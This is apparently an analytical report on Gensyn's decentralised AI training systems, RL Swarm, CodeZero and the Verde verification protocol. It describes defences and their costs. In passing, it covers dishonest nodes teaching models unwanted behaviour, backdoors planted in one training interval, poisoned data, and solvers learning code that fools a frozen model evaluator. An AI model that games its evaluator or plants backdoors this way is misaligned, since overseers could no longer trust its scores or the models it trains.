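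HACPO corrects for this by comparing answers with an average adjusted to the learner's own ability and by giving more weight to answers from stronger partners. It also gives less weight to answers that the learner would have been unlikely to write, and limits how much those answers can change the model. With these corrections, both the weaker and the stronger partner did better than they did alone. A weaker model can provide useful answers to a stronger one. Zhang and colleagues found that the 1.7-billion-parameter model had a higher success rate than its 4-billion-parameter partner on 8.4% of the problems they analysed.

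SAPO differs from simple sharing because it borrows whole rollouts and compares each answer only with others by the same model. Its eight test models also started out identical, which should have kept their answers fairly similar. The results of Zhang and colleagues are therefore not a direct refutation, but they cast doubt on Gensyn's expectation that a more varied swarm would benefit even more. SAPO's only correction for borrowed answers is GRPO's usual limits on the size of an update.

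*Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) compares three levels of sharing. In the first, models trained on all of each other's answers, and in the second they shared only scores. In the third, a model borrowed a peer's correct answer only when it had failed the question itself. The third offered the best balance between stability and learning something new. It might also reduce the swings in SAPO, though nobody seems to have tried it in a large swarm.

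The learning rate may also have contributed to those swings, since high rates can make training unstable. Amico and colleagues used 0.001, the default for the Adam optimiser, which is a thousand times the rate Zhang and colleagues used. But the SAPO models that trained alone also used 0.001 and were much steadier, so the learning rate cannot be the whole explanation.

### Thousands of volunteers

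Gensyn also ran SAPO as a public demonstration in which thousands of volunteers trained models on their own machines. After each round, a node could request an evaluation from a judge, a program that Gensyn controlled. The judge sent the node a random question from the nine ReasoningGYM task types, allowed its model one attempt, and scored the answer with the usual checking program. Amico and colleagues used these scores to compare models in the swarm with models of the same type that trained alone.

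Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model from the controlled test, did better in the swarm than alone. Its advantage in cumulative score became statistically significant after about 175 normalised rounds. Amico and colleagues adjusted for how many rounds each node had taken part in, because nodes often left, stopped or restarted. Qwen3-0.6B, a newer and stronger model, did about equally well in the swarm and alone.

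Amico and colleagues suggest that sharing helps "mid-capacity" models most, but two models of almost the same size are too few to establish this. The researchers also suspect that the stronger model would have benefited if nodes had chosen their rollouts more carefully. The filtering that complicates the controlled test cannot explain Qwen2.5's improvement in the public run, where nodes borrowed rollouts at random and did not discard useless ones.

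Self-selection, rather than sharing, could explain the difference in scores. Amico and colleagues don't describe randomly assigning nodes to the swarm or to training alone, so the two groups may have differed in hardware, settings or how long their owners kept them running. Nodes that last for hundreds of rounds are probably faster and more reliable than those that leave early. If one group had a higher proportion of these nodes, the scores could differ even if sharing had no effect. A significance test rules out chance, but not differences of this kind. Gensyn could have tested whether sharing caused the improvement by randomly assigning volunteers to the two groups.

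Volunteers also had reasons to take part that were unrelated to how well their models learned. Gensyn awarded participation points and published a leaderboard. In its token sale, it gave buyers who had used its test network a bonus that depended mostly on how much they had participated. Gensyn also announced that people had trained more than 2 million models on the network, a figure that measures activity rather than the quality of the models.

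The public run shows that the software works on many unequal machines whose owners join and leave, which the controlled test, with its eight identical processors, could not show.

Open participation also lets in dishonest nodes. Blagoev and colleagues found that dishonest nodes, even as a minority, could use shared answers to teach honest models unwanted behaviour, although a program scored every answer. Two defences stopped most of the attacks the researchers tried, but one is mainly suitable for networks in which every node runs the same model.

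### CodeZero and the pause

RL Swarm runs on GenRL, an open-source framework with separate modules for questions, scoring, training and communication. Users can replace any of these modules to build their own swarm, as Gensyn's *Introducing RL Swarm’s new backend* explains. Gensyn's *How It Works* reports that the company replaced the ReasoningGYM puzzles on 12 November 2025 with CodeZero, a set of programming tasks that used the same network.

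In CodeZero, proposers write programming problems with tests, solvers attempt them and share their rollouts, and evaluators score the results. Volunteers ran the solvers, which were models of 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters. Gensyn's *CodeZero* documentation describes five difficulty levels, which proposers adjust according to how often solvers succeed. If suitable problems run short, solvers can draw on two existing collections of programming exercises.

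The scoring changed. Running strangers' code on volunteers' computers is dangerous. According to Gensyn's *CodeZero* announcement, a language model instead reads the code and estimates whether it would pass its tests. The score also depends on formatting and on how well the code fits the problem.

This is safer but less reliable, because the evaluator can be wrong. Solvers learn to write whatever scores well, which may be code that looks right to the evaluator but doesn't work. The evaluator's weights are frozen, so it cannot learn from its mistakes. The announcement contains no results showing that solvers became better at programming or learned more in the swarm than alone.

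Gensyn has since stopped running official swarms. Its code repository carried a notice of this by May 2026, so CodeZero's official run lasted at most a little over six months. In November 2026, Gensyn's documentation page *RL Swarm (Paused)* still listed no official swarms, and its *Overview* page gave the company's current focus as Delphi, its prediction market. Neither page gave a restart date. The code remains public, so volunteers can still set up their own swarms.

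## A protocol guarantee and its cost: Verde

NoLoCo assumes that every node reports its weights truthfully. RL Swarm scores the answers that nodes share but does not check how they produced them. Verde is Gensyn's protocol for nodes that may lie. A client gives the same job, such as training a model, to two or more computing providers it has no reason to trust. Verde guarantees that the client gets the correct result if at least one provider is honest (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025).

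If all the providers return the same result, the client accepts it. If they disagree, a referee identifies who is wrong by checking one small piece of the work. This arrangement is called refereed delegation. The referee can be a much weaker computer than the providers', such as the client's own. A majority vote would need at least three providers, most of them honest.

The guarantee fails when every provider is dishonest. If they all return the same wrong result, nobody raises a dispute. If they return different wrong results, the referee rejects all but one and accepts the last. Suppose that 10% of providers cheat. A client who picks two at random has about a 1% chance of getting two cheats, and one who picks three has about a 0.1% chance of getting three. But these odds assume that the providers are independent. One person may own hundreds of nodes, and Arun and colleagues warn that providers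 may collude or share a faulty data centre.

### Other ways to check a job

A cryptographic proof needs no second provider. Along with the result, the provider computes a short proof that the client can check quickly. Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025 that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the job itself. For a model with 125 million parameters, they cite about 15 minutes of proving per training step. At that rate, the proofs for a run of 25,000 steps would take about 260 days.

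Proving inference, which means running a finished model, has since come to require much less computation. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that the best methods were still thousands of times slower than plain inference. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider prove that a particular model wrote a response but does not prove training. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. Refereed delegation still requires less computation, at about four times the normal amount for an 8-billion-parameter model, but its lead in inference is now much smaller than the 2025 estimate implies.

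Trusted hardware is another option, since some processors have a sealed area that can certify which program ran there. But according to Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production*, researchers have found vulnerabilities in early versions, and most graphics processors lack the feature. Clients also have to trust the manufacturer.

Heuristic checks look for signs of honest training. In Proof-of-Learning, the trainer saves checkpoints and a verifier reruns the stretches in which the weights changed most. Proof-of-Training-Data tests whether the model has memorised the text it was supposedly just trained on. Both take little compute, but researchers have shown practical attacks on Proof-of-Learning. Gensyn says both can also miss small changes to the data, which may be enough to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers).

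### Narrowing down a dispute

Before the job starts, the client fixes the model, its initial weights, the training data and the settings. The providers save checkpoints as they train and compute a hash of each one. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice nobody can make two different files with the same hash. The providers send the referee these hashes instead of gigabytes of weights, which commits them to their checkpoints.

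Suppose the job has 10,000 steps and the providers save a checkpoint every 1,000. The checkpoint hashes match up to step 6,000 but differ at step 7,000. Both providers rerun those 1,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 100. They then rerun the 100 steps that contain the first difference, saving every tenth step, and finally the ten steps that contain it, saving every step. The referee now knows the step at which the two runs first differed. Each provider has rerun 1,110 steps, or about 11% of the job.

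With $N$ intervals at each level, the share of the job that each provider reruns is at most:

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N^2} + \frac{1}{N^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

Arun and colleagues calculate that 20 checkpoints per level keep this under 6% and 100 keep it under 1.1%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the weights alone take up a few hundred gigabytes with 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes with 100. Adding the Adam optimiser's records, which are twice as large as the weights, brings each checkpoint to about 96 gigabytes, so 20 take up 1.9 terabytes and 100 take up 9.6.

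Even a single training step is too much work for a referee with little computing power, so the providers rerun the disputed step and hash the inputs and outputs of every operation in it, such as each matrix multiplication. These hashes are the leaves of a Merkle tree, a structure that combines many hashes into one. Each provider already sent this combined hash for that checkpoint, so neither can now change its account of the step.

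The referee finds the first operation on which the two records differ. If the providers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the client's description of the model. If they disagree about an input, the referee checks which version matches the hashes that both accepted earlier. The referee runs the operation itself only if the providers agree on the operation and its inputs but claim different outputs. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Large matrix multiplications can be split into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

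*Verde*, Gensyn's summary of the paper, suggests that a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) could act as the referee. Arun and colleagues leave this to future work because smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain have no built-in support for the decimal arithmetic that neural networks use. An honest provider must also keep its checkpoints and stay online until the dispute ends, which is difficult for a home computer.

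### Why honest machines disagree

The referee assumes that two honest providers will produce exactly the same bits. Ordinary machine-learning software doesn't ensure this, because computers round numbers after every operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, the order of a sum can change its result:

$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

$$100{,}000{,}000 + (-100{,}000{,}000 + 1) = 0$$

Near 100 million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are eight apart, so adding 1 to −100,000,000 gives −100,000,000 again. Because of this rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different processor models split them differently. Two honest providers with different hardware would therefore get slightly different weights, and their hashes would not match.

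Gensyn's RepOps (Reproducible Operators) library fixes the order of additions. To multiply two matrices, a computer calculates each entry of the result as a sum of products. RepOps lets the processor work on many entries at once but always adds the products within each entry in the same order. It also replaces the usual implementations of functions such as exponentials and sines, whose results can differ between processors. PyTorch, the standard machine-learning software, has a deterministic mode too, but Gensyn notes that it gives repeatable results only on the same type of hardware.

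*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) instead has providers calculate in 64-bit precision, round to 32 bits and record the rounding decisions that could have gone either way. Arun and colleagues report that this adds 20 to 40 percent overhead to training, less than RepOps adds, but produces 18 megabytes of records per step for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A run of 25,000 steps would produce 450 gigabytes. The method also assumes that rounding errors never spread beyond the extra bits.

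### What identical bits cost

Fixing the order leaves some of a processor's parallel capacity unused. Arun and colleagues state in their introduction that RepOps adds less than 30% to the time for large matrix multiplications. Their benchmarks are less favourable, with about 35% on Nvidia's T4 and 60–70% on its RTX 3090, a card for home computers. For small matrices, the overhead is around 200%. These are the overheads for whole models, compared with ordinary PyTorch:

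| Model | Processor (memory) | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4 (16 GB) | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100 (40 GB) | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4 (16 GB) | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

The overhead of about 60% that Arun and colleagues highlight is for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100, a data-centre processor. With that overhead, two providers together cost 3.2 times as much as one ordinary run, before any dispute. On the T4, training the same model takes 4.7 times as long as usual, so two providers would cost about 9.5 times as much.

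All of these tests used 32-bit numbers, because graphics processors follow the common arithmetic standard most consistently at that precision. Developers often train in 16 bits to save memory and time, so the overhead compared with normal practice is probably higher than the table shows. The A100s did not have enough memory to train the 8-billion-parameter model in 32 bits, and Arun and colleagues measured only a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights.

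In the paper, RepOps also works on only one processor per provider. When several processors train a model together, they must divide the work and combine their results in a fixed order, including in any all-reduce. Arun and colleagues expect the same approach to work there but leave it to future research. As tested, Verde can check the training of a model that fits on one processor, but Gensyn wants to train much larger models distributed across many.

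### Checking only part of the job

Gensyn has since proposed a cheaper version for training. One provider does the whole job and commits to its checkpoints, and a second provider reruns one interval that a blockchain picks at random. With 20 intervals, the total falls from 3.2 to about 1.7 times the ordinary cost. Gensyn would also penalize cheating by far more than the job pays, so that a rational provider has no reason to cheat.

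This replaces the guarantee with an assumption about the provider's motives. A provider that fakes one of a job's 20 intervals saves a twentieth of the job's cost and has a 5% chance of being caught. If it only wants to save work, any penalty larger than the cost of the whole job makes faking unprofitable. But if planting a backdoor in one interval is worth \$10,000 to an attacker, the penalty would have to exceed \$190,000. Few owners of home computers could put up a deposit that large, and some attackers would not care about the money.

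### Accepting small differences

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) avoids RepOps' overhead by accepting small differences between results. The provider runs the model with the manufacturer's usual software. Anyone who reruns the job and finds too large a difference can open a dispute, which is narrowed down to one operation much as in Verde. The result of that operation is first checked against a mathematical limit on rounding error. This limit is loose, so a result that passes can still go to a committee, whose members rerun the operation and vote using a tighter limit, based on the differences measured across four types of Nvidia processor.

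On an 8-billion-parameter model, TAO's settings slowed inference by only 0.3%. Yao and colleagues also tried to change models' predictions by adding tiny errors to many operations. None of these attacks got past the tighter limits, even when those limits were loosened threefold, and 1,000 honest runs set off no false alarms. With only the mathematical limit, up to 2.4% of the attacks on the language model succeeded. The committee is therefore important, and most of its members must be honest, which is a stronger assumption than Verde's one honest provider. Unreliable nodes also face a risk, because a party that misses a deadline in a dispute loses that round.

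Yao and colleagues tested TAO only on inference and discuss training as an extension. TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), which was designed for inference, compares compact hashes of a model's intermediate values and also tolerates small differences. Gensyn argues that this approach would fail in training, because each step starts from the weights the last one produced, so the differences grow. A verifier could avoid that by starting each step from the provider's own saved weights. But a dishonest provider might then push the weights slightly in the same direction thousands of times, staying within the allowed difference each time. Yao and colleagues found that small errors do not build up within one run of a model, but they might still build up over many training steps.

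### Where Gensyn uses it

Gensyn has used Verde for evaluations rather than training. *Introducing Judge* describes a system in which an AI model assesses evidence or answers and others can check its verdict. In Judge's first public game, models from RL Swarm bet on the answer to a reasoning problem as more evidence appeared, and Judge settled the bets.

RepOps is now part of the Reproducible Execution Environment (REE), a software package for inference. Each run produces a receipt that ties the output to the model, prompt and settings, and anyone with supported hardware can rerun the job and compare the outputs. REE supports models of up to 72 billion parameters, split over several processors in one machine if necessary. In April 2026, Gensyn reported cutting the overhead of the reproducible mode threefold, so the paper's inference figures may be out of date.

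Checking text can also be faster than writing it. A model normally writes one token at a time, but a verifier already has the whole text and can process it in a single pass. Both sides need compatible versions of the software, however, because an update can change the output bits. Gensyn warns that receipts from earlier versions may not match under the current one. Parts of REE are proprietary, so outsiders can rerun a job but cannot inspect all the code they are running.

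*Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators* (Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) won the Best Poster Award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. The award is a sign that security researchers are interested in the work, but Verde has not yet been demonstrated on a large training run.

### Can Verde check NoLoCo or RL Swarm?

To replay a job, a provider needs all of its inputs in the right order. That is simple when one machine trains on a fixed dataset. In NoLoCo, a replica's weights also depend on which partners it was paired with and what they sent. A shared random seed could fix the pairings in advance, but the partners' weights would still have to be logged. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, each exchange is 2.6 gigabytes, so a run with 500 exchanges would need a log of at least 1.3 terabytes per replica. Because NoLoCo also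 routes data randomly between pipeline stages, the log would have to include the data that nodes pass on at every inner step.

RL Swarm would be easier to log because its nodes exchange text. A node that borrowed four 32-kilobyte rollouts in each of 2,000 rounds would need to store only about 256 megabytes. Each node would have to record exactly which rollouts it used, because the pool it chooses from changes constantly.

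In both systems, the log must match what the other nodes sent, or a cheating node could invent its inputs. The senders could sign hashes of their messages to prevent this. Even then, a successful replay would show only that a node trained correctly on what it received, and other nodes could still share misleading answers.

The same limit applies to a job on a single machine. If the client's data are poisoned, an honest provider will train a poisoned model, and Verde will confirm the result. Ortega, Decker and Boneville make a similar point about receipts in *Introducing REE*: "A receipt is not a lie detector."

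*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) applies the idea of competing providers to a separate problem, judging whether a model is any good. Two powerful parties, at least one of them honest, help a weak client choose the better of two models. The client may need to obtain only one correct answer itself, which helps when each answer requires an expensive laboratory experiment. But if the choice must be nearly optimal even when both models make very few errors, the two parties may need computation that grows exponentially with the size of the input. Canetti and colleagues show that no general method can avoid this, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard.
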